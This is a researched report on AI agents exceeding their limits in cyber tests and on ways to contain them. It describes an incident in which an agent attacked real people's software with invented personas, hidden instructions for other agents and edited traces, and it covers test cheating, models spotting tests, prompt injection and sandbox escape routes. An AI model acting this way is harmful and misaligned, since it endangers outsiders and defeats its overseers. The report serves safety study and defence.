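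AISI looks for this behaviour in its cyber tests and calls it cheating, meaning any shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. Every model it has checked attempted to cheat. Over 475 runs per model, the rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The models searched the web for answers, probed the test software and attacked systems outside the task. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time.

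One of these cases went beyond AISI's own systems. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says a configuration error had made a task impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code that contacted outside internet services and set off a security alert, but did no damage.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

From 25 to 28 July 2026, agents in another AISI test acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the test compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI allowed the agents to use the internet, as a human attacker could, and switched off the developers' misuse classifiers. Both were standard in its cyber testing.

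The most serious actions came from Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected users. According to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes, the agent searched for public software projects related to its task and found one that it wrongly believed was connected with the range. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. It proposed a malicious change to the project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it. It also sent malicious files to real people and left hidden instructions for their coding agents. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

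AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. By then the behaviour had been going on for three days. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
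|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither is a general rate. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. That agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used those accounts, so one bad run could lead to others.

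Even if the 43 runs had been independent, they would be too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5's true rate under the same conditions would run from about 11% to 35%. Ordinary customers also cannot use these models with the classifiers off, and AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

### How a difficult task became an attack on strangers

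AISI's explanation begins with persistence. When one approach fails, an agent tries another, and some of the approaches Mythos 5 found involved deceiving people, although nobody had told it to. In a closed environment, this persistence might only spoil a test score, but on the open internet the agent may next try a system that belongs to someone uninvolved.

The challenge was also difficult, and in a number of runs an error in AISI's prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of scope. Impossible tasks had contributed to the Hugging Face break-in too. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

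AISI had opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also had no system for watching the runs as they happened, and the alert came from general security monitoring.

The last factor was that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, as Out-Law notes in its summary of the technical report. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training, which teaches a model to act as people intend, would not need such instructions.

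Stating the limit would probably have helped, but it might not have been enough. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 security tasks with three versions of the prompt. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four cheated more when told not to. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's own infrastructure, which is arguably worse.

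Harm was avoided mainly because people were careful. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and the invented supporters didn't change the maintainer's mind. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. The agents never tried to break out of AISI's sandbox or attack its internal systems. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but warns that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

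AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By October it had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring, changed how it designs tests, and resumed most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Did the agent know its targets were real?

In August, AISI could not say when Mythos 5 understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it thought the scenario was fictional. During the attack, the agent had called the people it was targeting "personas". In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the agent.

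They took the compaction summary from just before Mythos 5 proposed the malicious change. They removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some runs they let the model continue its task, with simulated tool results so that nobody could be harmed. In others they asked it directly about the maintainer.

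After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers then added a "DO NOT ATTACK" section to the summary, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 often justified itself by stating that the maintainer was simulated, but its reasons did not support this. For example, it took the project's file of instructions for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Occasionally it treated the date, 2026, as evidence that the environment was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" because the errors consistently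 allowed the model to continue with its task.

The experiment shows that Mythos 5 could give the right answer about the maintainer and still act against it. It is harder to establish what the model "knew" during the incident, because the evidence consists of its answers and written reasoning, which may not reveal what drives its actions. The result also depends on the question. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models. In many attacks, the models' reasoning did not mention harm to real people.

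### Similar incidents at AI companies

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, first disclosed on 30 July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber tests. The company later found a fourth, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In all four, Claude was told that an outside partner's test environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. These models had better reason than Mythos 5 did in AISI's test to think their targets were fake.

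That reason does not fully excuse them. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same bias in Mythos 5's reasoning in one of these incidents. Anthropic's monitor, which reviews records after a run, would probably have missed the behaviour because the reasoning made it look legitimate.

Anthropic also searched for other cases, and its results make them look much rarer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first three incidents turned up in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. That is one in 47,000 transcripts, compared with nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs at AISI. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The count includes only serious cases that the scans detected, and the first scan missed a whole set of transcripts, including the one with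 the fourth incident. Even so, the gap between these figures and AISI's shows that a rate from one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another.

In August, Meta disclosed that a testing error had given one of its models internet access, and that the model then exploited a vulnerability at another company, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite a September statement by Google that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. The same month, OpenAI published notices of two more incidents, one involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

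Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the NCSC, objects to treating these cases as one problem, because OpenAI's agents found their own way out, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs by accident, and AISI allowed access on purpose. Martin says nobody was monitoring the agents in any of the cases. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research sees a shared cause in the models. Developers have large financial incentives to stop this behaviour, but several have still failed.

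Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, attributes the behavior more to the people who set up the tests: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." This explains why the agents had the skills and the opportunity, but not why some models refuse to attack outsiders when given a similar task.

### How often do agents overstep in tests?

AISI compared eight models in 100 simulated scenarios based on its incident. Each scenario gave the agent a cyber challenge with a specified target and a record of earlier failed attempts. AISI measured how often agents tried to deliver malicious code to someone unconnected with the challenge, and examined the reasoning of those that did not.

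| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

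Of the two zeros at the bottom, Opus 5.5's is more reassuring. It mostly stopped because an attack would break the rules or hurt someone, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly couldn't work out how to make an attack succeed, so it might attack if the task were easier.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks unrelated to hacking. Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated work environments and repeats each variant five times. The tracker gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. In December 2026 the rates ran from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

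AISI counted attacks on strangers, while Gray Swan counted offences as small as deleting a colleague's file, so a rate in one test is a poor guide to the rate in the other. Comparing models within a test is more useful. Opus 5.5 did well in both, with rates of 0% in AISI's scenarios and 4.1% in Gray Swan's.

Cheating on small tasks may also be a warning about larger ones. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) takes this argument from Gray Swan's report. A Ukrainian news item, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), mentions supporting Anthropic research from August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to behave badly in more serious ways. AISI's figures support the argument less clearly. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated about equally often in its July study,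 at 11.4% and 12.6%, but only Sol tried to deliver malicious code in the simulated scenarios.

### What happens when a model recognises the test

A test can overstate the danger if the model concludes that its targets are simulated and attacks them when it would have left real ones alone. It can also understate the danger, because a model may behave better than usual if it suspects that someone is checking whether it respects its limits.

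GPT-6 Astra is an example of the first. In 89% of its runs in AISI's scenarios, its reasoning described the tool results as fabricated, which they were. Its 32% attack rate may therefore be higher than it would be on the real internet, but the attacks still broke the rules of the task.

Anthropic's newer models are examples of the second. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as intended, in only 2% of runs. Its successors did so far more often, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of cases. OpenAI's newer models can also often tell when they are in a test and may give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

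A simple calculation shows how misleading this could be. If a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those, and oversteps at a rate m in the rest, then the measured rate is

(1 − r) × m

With r at 90% and m at 30%, the test measures a rate of 3%, although the model oversteps in 30% of the situations it takes to be real. This is an extreme case, because a model that mentions the possibility of a test does not necessarily change its behaviour, and one that behaves well because it thinks someone may be watching might also do so in real use.

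Evaluators also can't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model said it was in a simulation. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. An agent that mistakes real work for a test may do damage while believing nothing is at stake. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

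### Capability, training or test conditions?

Greater capability explains some of the pattern. In AISI's scenarios, the attack rate rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. AISI suggests this is partly because stronger models overcome practical obstacles that stopped weaker ones. But Mythos 5.1, which came after Mythos 5, almost never attacked, and some of the strongest public models have the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests. Capability seems to determine what an agent can do once it exceeds its instructions more than it determines whether the agent exceeds them.

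Training is the best explanation for the differences between models. Within each test the models faced much the same conditions, yet their rates differed widely and did not rise or fall with capability. AISI similarly said in its July study that cheating depends largely on how developers train a model. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, whether or not they were true. They could not check this because they had no access to the details of Anthropic's training.

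Because models can recognize when they are being tested, it is hard to tell how much training has improved the newer ones. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of being tested. AISI says it cannot confidently credit training. Gray Swan's tests use ordinary work tasks, which may look less like safety tests than a hacking challenge does. The low rates in those tests are therefore some evidence of real improvement, but they don't show how the same models would behave on a long and nearly impossible task.

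Whether overreach harms outsiders depends most on test conditions. When Kouremetis changed only the prompt, the same models cheated about a quarter as often. Mythos 5 could not have approached the maintainer without an internet connection, whatever its training. AISI now advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and to limit in advance how far it could get.

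## Can a system limit an agent whatever its model decides?

A system can block an action whatever the model decides, if ordinary code can recognise the action and the agent cannot tamper with that code. A refund tool that rejects any amount above the price paid will do so whether the request resulted from a mistake, a forged email or deliberate cheating by the model. Such limits have stopped most attacks in published tests, but they often block legitimate work too. They are also software, so an agent that can find zero-days may be able to break them.

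### Limits on what an agent can reach

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host machine, above all its kernel, the core of the operating system. The Stack, a technology news site, reports a talk that the OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj gave on 1 July 2026, a week before OpenAI's test agents reached the internet. He compared four ways to run an agent's code:

| Method | What separates the code from the host | Remaining way out |
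|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | Very little, since it deals directly with the host's kernel | A flaw in the kernel |
| Container | A restricted view of files, processes and networks | A flaw in the kernel, which it still shares |
| gVisor, a tool from Google | An extra layer that intercepts many requests to the kernel | A flaw in gVisor, then one in the kernel |
| MicroVM, a stripped-down virtual machine | Its own kernel | A flaw in the virtualisation software |

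Bhardwaj preferred microVMs because they make escape much harder, though not impossible. But even a perfect sandbox does not control how an agent uses the access it needs for its job. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, McKerchar points out that a sandboxed agent with a secret and an internet connection can still leak the secret.

An outbound network control deals with that problem by restricting which outside addresses the agent may contact. The strictest version allows only addresses on a list. This suits an agent that uses three known services, but not one that must research a topic on the open web. For agents that need wider access, McKerchar suggests weaker measures, such as blocking newly registered websites, flagging large uploads and scanning outgoing traffic for anything that looks like a password or key. A listed service can also become a way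 out if it has its own internet connection, as OpenAI's package service did.

A deployer can give an agent credentials that open only what the task needs and that expire quickly, so that a stolen one soon stops working. The deployer can also keep credentials away from the agent entirely. The agent then asks for an action by name, and a separate program adds the credential, sends the request and returns the result. But if the agent can choose the destination, a hijacked agent could have the credential sent to an attacker, so McKerchar recommends also fixing the address and format of sensitive requests.

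In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a system in which one program approves an action and another carries it out. The system blocked 77.8% of attempts to replay an old approval when approvals were reusable, and all of them after Jing made approvals single-use.

A fixed list of permitted actions replaces a general tool, such as a shell, with a few functions that accept only certain inputs. The alternative is to let the agent write any command and use a filter to block dangerous ones. This is difficult because the same command can be written in many ways. When Jing tried filtering, 43.6% of disguised dangerous commands got through. A fixed list avoids this problem, but the agent can no longer improvise, and someone has to define a function for every service the agent uses. A permitted function can also do harm, for example by refunding the wrong customer.

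If each agent has its own identity, a service can tell it apart from its user and from other agents. An administrator can then trace an action to one agent and cut off its access without locking out the rest. Separate identities also help when one agent has to approve another's work. Jing quotes an industry warning that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". Code can use the identities to reject an approval from the agent that made the request, but this check may not catch two agents that cooperate, a case Jing did not test.

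### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Access limits reduce the damage a hijacked agent can do, while other designs try to stop an outsider's text from choosing the agent's actions at all. The simplest is the Agents Rule of Two, which McKerchar describes as allowing an agent at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive systems, and it can change things in the outside world. The rule also covers attacks that the lethal trifecta leaves out, such as deleting an inbox. However, an agent that follows the rule could still read strangers' posts and publish an attacker's text in its replies, even with no access to anything sensitive.

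Many useful agents need all three properties, so researchers have looked for ways to divide them between models. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a privileged model that has tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. If the user asks for a summary of an email, the quarantined model writes it and ordinary software stores it under a label. The privileged model can then use the label to tell the software to display the summary, without reading the summary itself.

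*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, including this one. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it works | Example | What an attacker might still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A shop's chatbot sends a link to the customer's last order | Write a request that makes it pick the wrong action |
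| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before any tool returns data | An assistant emails today's schedule to the user's boss | Change the text of the email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | An agent finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department | Get a false invoice included |
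| Dual-model | A model with tools directs a model without them | An assistant finds an address in an email and writes to it | Substitute another address |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | An assistant formats the schedule, then emails it | Change the text of the email |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | A chatbot quotes a price after the customer's demand for a discount is gone | Influence the query |

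These patterns work by making an agent less general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language models.

### One email request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is a code-then-execute design that also tracks where each piece of data came from. It fixes a weakness in the dual-model pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes may get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. The privileged model never sees the address, so it would then send the document to the attacker.

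Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the remedy with a simpler example. The user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and sends a reminder to that address. The program already contains the reminder's subject and text.
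2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it with its source and with who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted because it came from the email.
4. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks a policy, which is a short piece of code that looks at the requested action, its inputs and their tags. This policy allows emails only to trusted recipients.
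5. If the user's settings list the address as trusted, the interpreter sends the reminder. Otherwise, it can ask the user to approve it.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The privileged model never reads the instruction, and no line of the program forwards an inbox. The instruction can at most make the quarantined model return a false address. If the attacker's address is not on the trusted list, the interpreter will send the reminder only if the user approves.

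### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add an action to the program and that no action runs unless the policy allows it. Both guarantees hold even if an attacker completely fools the quarantined model.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analyzes dual-model agents in general and reaches the same result, that an injection can make an answer wrong but cannot add a call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models a similar email request and finds that an injected prompt cannot change the subject or body, while the recipient's address keeps its untrusted label.

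CaMeL does not guarantee that the answers are right. If the policy allows messages to anyone in the user's address book, a malicious email could still redirect Bob's reminder to another contact. CaMeL is also not designed to prevent harm from text alone, such as a misleading summary that the user then believes. Because it treats the user's request as trusted, it offers little protection if the user pastes in an attacker's text.

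Information can also leak through what the program does, even when the tags on the data are correct. Suppose the program emails an outside contact only if the user's private notes mention a merger. Even if the email contains nothing from the notes, the contact can infer from its arrival that the notes mention a merger. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind.

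Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can do this well. A strict policy causes frequent requests for approval, which users may grant without thinking.

CaMeL's policies check one action at a time, so they cannot easily express a rule about the whole task, such as a requirement to resolve every security ticket the agent opens. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that checks the whole program against such rules before it runs. If the program could break a rule, the privileged model gets an explanation and can try again. The check may reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops.

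The hardest tasks to secure are those in which untrusted text has to determine the action. If a user asks an agent to read an email and add any proposed meeting to the calendar, the sender's words must affect what the agent does. CaMeL can ask the user to confirm, but Narisetty and colleagues note that nobody has a principled account of which such tasks can be made secure.

### The cost in completed tasks

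Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with OpenAI's o3 model on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded, but the system used almost three times as many tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt.

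*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured a much larger loss with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper also proposes and tests a design that relaxes the separation between the two models. An Explore Agent reads everything but cannot take privileged actions, while a Safe Agent can act but never sees the untrusted text. Before each step, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters, depending on the test. The design relies on the observation that attacks on the latest models usually need long texts, while a useful hint can be short.

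| Test | Agent | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Repairing software, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Two models with no communication | 0% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |

In the software test, the untrusted text was the bug report. Blocking all communication made the agent that could edit the code perfectly secure but useless, because it did not know what to repair.

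Hu and colleagues gave CaMeL three attempts to write a working program instead of the usual ten, but this explains only about four points of its loss. The choice of model probably explains more, because CaMeL needs a model that can plan a whole task in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

Twin Agent also performs worse on some tasks than its average suggests. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, which involve workplace messaging, completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. In the software test, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the undefended agent at the hint lengths used. Although code enforces the length limit, the hint still reaches the model that acts, so security depends partly on how well that model resists it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the design has no formal guarantee.

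Jing's study covers dangerous commands regardless of why the agent issued them, so it applies to overreach as well as hijacking. Without any controls, 98.3% of disguised dangerous commands succeeded. An approval gate and other checks cut this to 30.8%, and adding a sandbox cut it to 7.7%. The full system also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). Jing attributes these refusals to the gate and the sandbox allowing changes to different folders, so better configuration might avoid some of them.

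Instructions alone did far worse. When Jing told three models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to seek approval before doing anything dangerous, 90% to 100% of the disguised commands still got through. These figures count a command as getting through even if the model asked for approval, because an agent might approve its own request. They would be lower if a careful person reviewed the requests.

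Some designs reportedly limit agents without making them much less useful. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) label each agent and tool and block forbidden flows of information between them. Their system stopped every attack in their tests and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent, while an older design, IsolateGPT, reduced task completion by up to 34%. But they assume that the tools are trustworthy and that agents exceed their privileges only when an outsider prompts them to, which excludes the overreach in OpenAI's and AISI's tests.

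### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these results come from tests against fixed sets of attacks, and such tests have been misleading before. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of twelve defences that relied on training, prompting or filters. The reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them, but attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

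Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent, the safeguard from the compaction study, in which a model writes a policy and ordinary code enforces it. With an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. They next disguised the malicious action as a necessary and already authorised step, hoping that the model writing the policy would permit it. Only 2.6% of these attacks succeeded.

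This is weak evidence that Progent can withstand a determined attacker. The disguise may have made the instruction less persuasive to the agent itself, and the study tried only one type of adaptive attack on one weak model. Protection also had drawbacks, since task completion fell from 45% to 26% under the adaptive attack and the agent made about 15 times as many model calls. In the compaction study, an attacker's text that appeared to come from the user made Progent almost useless. Attackers may find it much harder to manipulate the code that enforces a policy than the model that writes it.

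In a stronger test of Twin Agent, the attackers completely controlled the Explore Agent's hints and succeeded in 11 of 232 tasks, or 4.7%. When Hu and colleagues ran those 11 tasks five more times, no attack succeeded, so Twin Agent's failures seem to have been partly random. An attacker who can keep trying could therefore still succeed.

### When the agent attacks its own limits

All these tests assume that the agent cannot break the interpreter, gate or sandbox that enforces the limits. This assumption becomes less safe as agents get better at hacking. CaMeL's guarantee, for example, does not cover an agent that finds a flaw in CaMeL's interpreter.

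Even a small enforcement program can have such flaws. Jing's had 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules, and testing revealed four defects that design review had missed. When Jing ran the attacks against the real sandbox, one command deleted a decoy file that should have been out of reach. The command needed no zero-day because the sandbox did not restrict deletions on a different drive.

Developers therefore use several layers, in the hope that one will hold if another fails. Suppose there are three and an agent can defeat each one time in ten. If the failures are independent, it defeats all three one time in a thousand:

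0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The result changes if all three layers depend on the same credential or component, and its failure defeats them all. Let s be the chance that the shared part fails, and q the chance that a given layer fails when the shared part holds. The chance that all three layers fail is then

s + (1 − s)q³

The table keeps each layer's overall failure rate at one in ten and changes only how much of it comes from the shared part:

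| Chance that the shared part fails | Chance that all three layers fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1% (about 1 in 93) |
| 1 in 20 | 5.0% (about 1 in 20) |
| 1 in 10 | 10% (1 in 10) |

If the layers share a part that fails one time in 100, a complete failure becomes about 11 times as likely, even though each layer appears as reliable as before when tested alone. The shared credential and the package service were such parts in OpenAI's test environment.

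Greater skill in an agent can also make every layer less effective. If a better model defeats each of three independent layers 30% of the time instead of 10%, its chance of defeating all three rises 27-fold, from 0.1% to 2.7%. The same layers may therefore be adequate for one model but inadequate for its successor.

OpenAI now designs its research systems on the assumption that any single task, service or machine may be compromised. It is adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits, and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent accesses them. These changes make the layers of defense less dependent on each other, though the layers could still share a flaw that nobody has noticed.

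### Can containment keep up?

Heidy Khlaaf, who audited high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants before she joined the AI Now Institute, favours much stricter isolation. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), she calls sandboxes "notoriously insecure" and says OpenAI's environment was not truly sealed because of its package service. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect a system from the internet, which is called an air gap.

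Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, similarly argues in The Stack that people or other agents could have placed the packages in a read-only location. He says high-security tests normally use a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction.

Physical isolation is a strong safeguard for hacking tests, because software cannot easily reach outside systems without a connection. But it would not work for a calendar agent that has to read and send email. Even in tests, it may rule out tasks that need live websites, which is one reason developers allow connections.

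Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, supports stronger containment but warns that people should prepare for a world where "even best practices aren't really good enough". An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that the company always tries to patch the holes its models find, but cannot patch everything "that a creative AI can do".

OpenAI has a more hopeful plan, which is to give agents less to attack and use AI to find the remaining flaws before the agents do. Removing a service also removes any undiscovered flaws in it. Defenders have some advantages in the search, since they can give their models the source code and weeks to work before an agent enters the system. The models that check the defences can also improve as attacking models do.

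There is a stronger case for removing services than for trying to find every flaw in those that remain. A developer testing its most capable model has no better model to check the sandbox with, and the checker has to find every usable route out, while the agent needs only one. Nobody can tell how many flaws a search has missed. AI-assisted hardening may well keep pace for a small system that rarely changes, but it is harder to rely on for a large company network that gets new software every day.

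### How widely are these designs used?

According to McKerchar, no mainstream agent harness, such as Claude Code, GitHub Copilot Agent or Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern by May 2026. One obstacle is that developers have to rewrite an agent to use CaMeL, whereas Progent can sit between an existing agent and its tools. Some companies have also abandoned trial projects because the restrictions made the agents useless.

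Some products use parts of these designs, such as Muse's way of entering passwords and Anthropic's use of sub-agents to read web pages. Sandboxes are much more common. Most harnesses now include one, but users often have to switch it on.

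## How much do training, filters and human approval add?

Training, filters and human approval make harmful actions less likely, but they do not cap the damage the way ordinary code can. In published tests, attackers who adapted their methods to training and filters usually got past them, and people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Agents still need these measures because code often can't distinguish harmful actions from useful ones.

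### Ranking instructions by source

OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by where they come from. System messages have the highest priority, followed by the developer's instructions, then the user's requests, then text from tools. A model should ignore an instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one. For example, if a developer tells a maths tutor not to give away answers and a student asks for the answer, the tutor should offer a hint.

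The training uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for following the higher-ranked of two conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes several ways this can go wrong. The model may have learned the ranking but still fail because the instructions are complicated. If a second model grades the answers, it may grade them wrongly. The model may also learn to refuse harmless requests, because refusing is an easy way to avoid breaking a rule. OpenAI therefore built a training set of very simple conflicts whose answers a short program can grade, such as a request that conflicts with a rule to answer only "yes" or "no".

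After this training, a version of GPT-5 Mini scored 0.95 out of 1 on conflicts between developer and user, up from 0.83. It also got better at resisting malicious instructions in tool results. OpenAI says the model stayed useful overall, although its win rate in chat against an older model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%.

Ranking depends on the harness labelling text correctly, which the harnesses in the compaction tests did not do. It also does little against false information, such as the wrong account number in the forged rent notice from those tests, because ranking applies only to instructions.

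### Training against simulated attackers

In adversarial training, a developer attacks its own model and trains it to resist the attacks that succeed. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes how OpenAI does this for its browser agent. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to find prompt injections that work over long tasks. When this model finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it and uses records of the attack to improve its other safeguards. The Decoder reports that one such discovery led to a security update for the agent, and that OpenAI was optimistic about reducing the risk over time but did not promise to eliminate it.

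Developers have to keep changing the attacks during training. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points to earlier research on image recognition, where training on a fixed collection of attacks failed quickly once attackers adapted. Models became meaningfully more robust only when developers generated new attacks against them throughout training, and then only against the kinds of attack used. Adversarial training can therefore prepare an agent for attacks the simulated attacker can find, but a person may think of others. It also can't teach an agent to spot a forged approval that looks exactly like a genuine one.

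### Filters on what an agent reads and does

An input classifier checks text before the agent uses it. It can recognise familiar attacks, but OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) warns that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks criminals use to deceive employees. Spotting a plausible false email is as hard as spotting a lie, and the classifier often lacks the context it needs. One such attack, reported by outside researchers in 2025, used a message that looked like ordinary office correspondence and worked half the time in tests.

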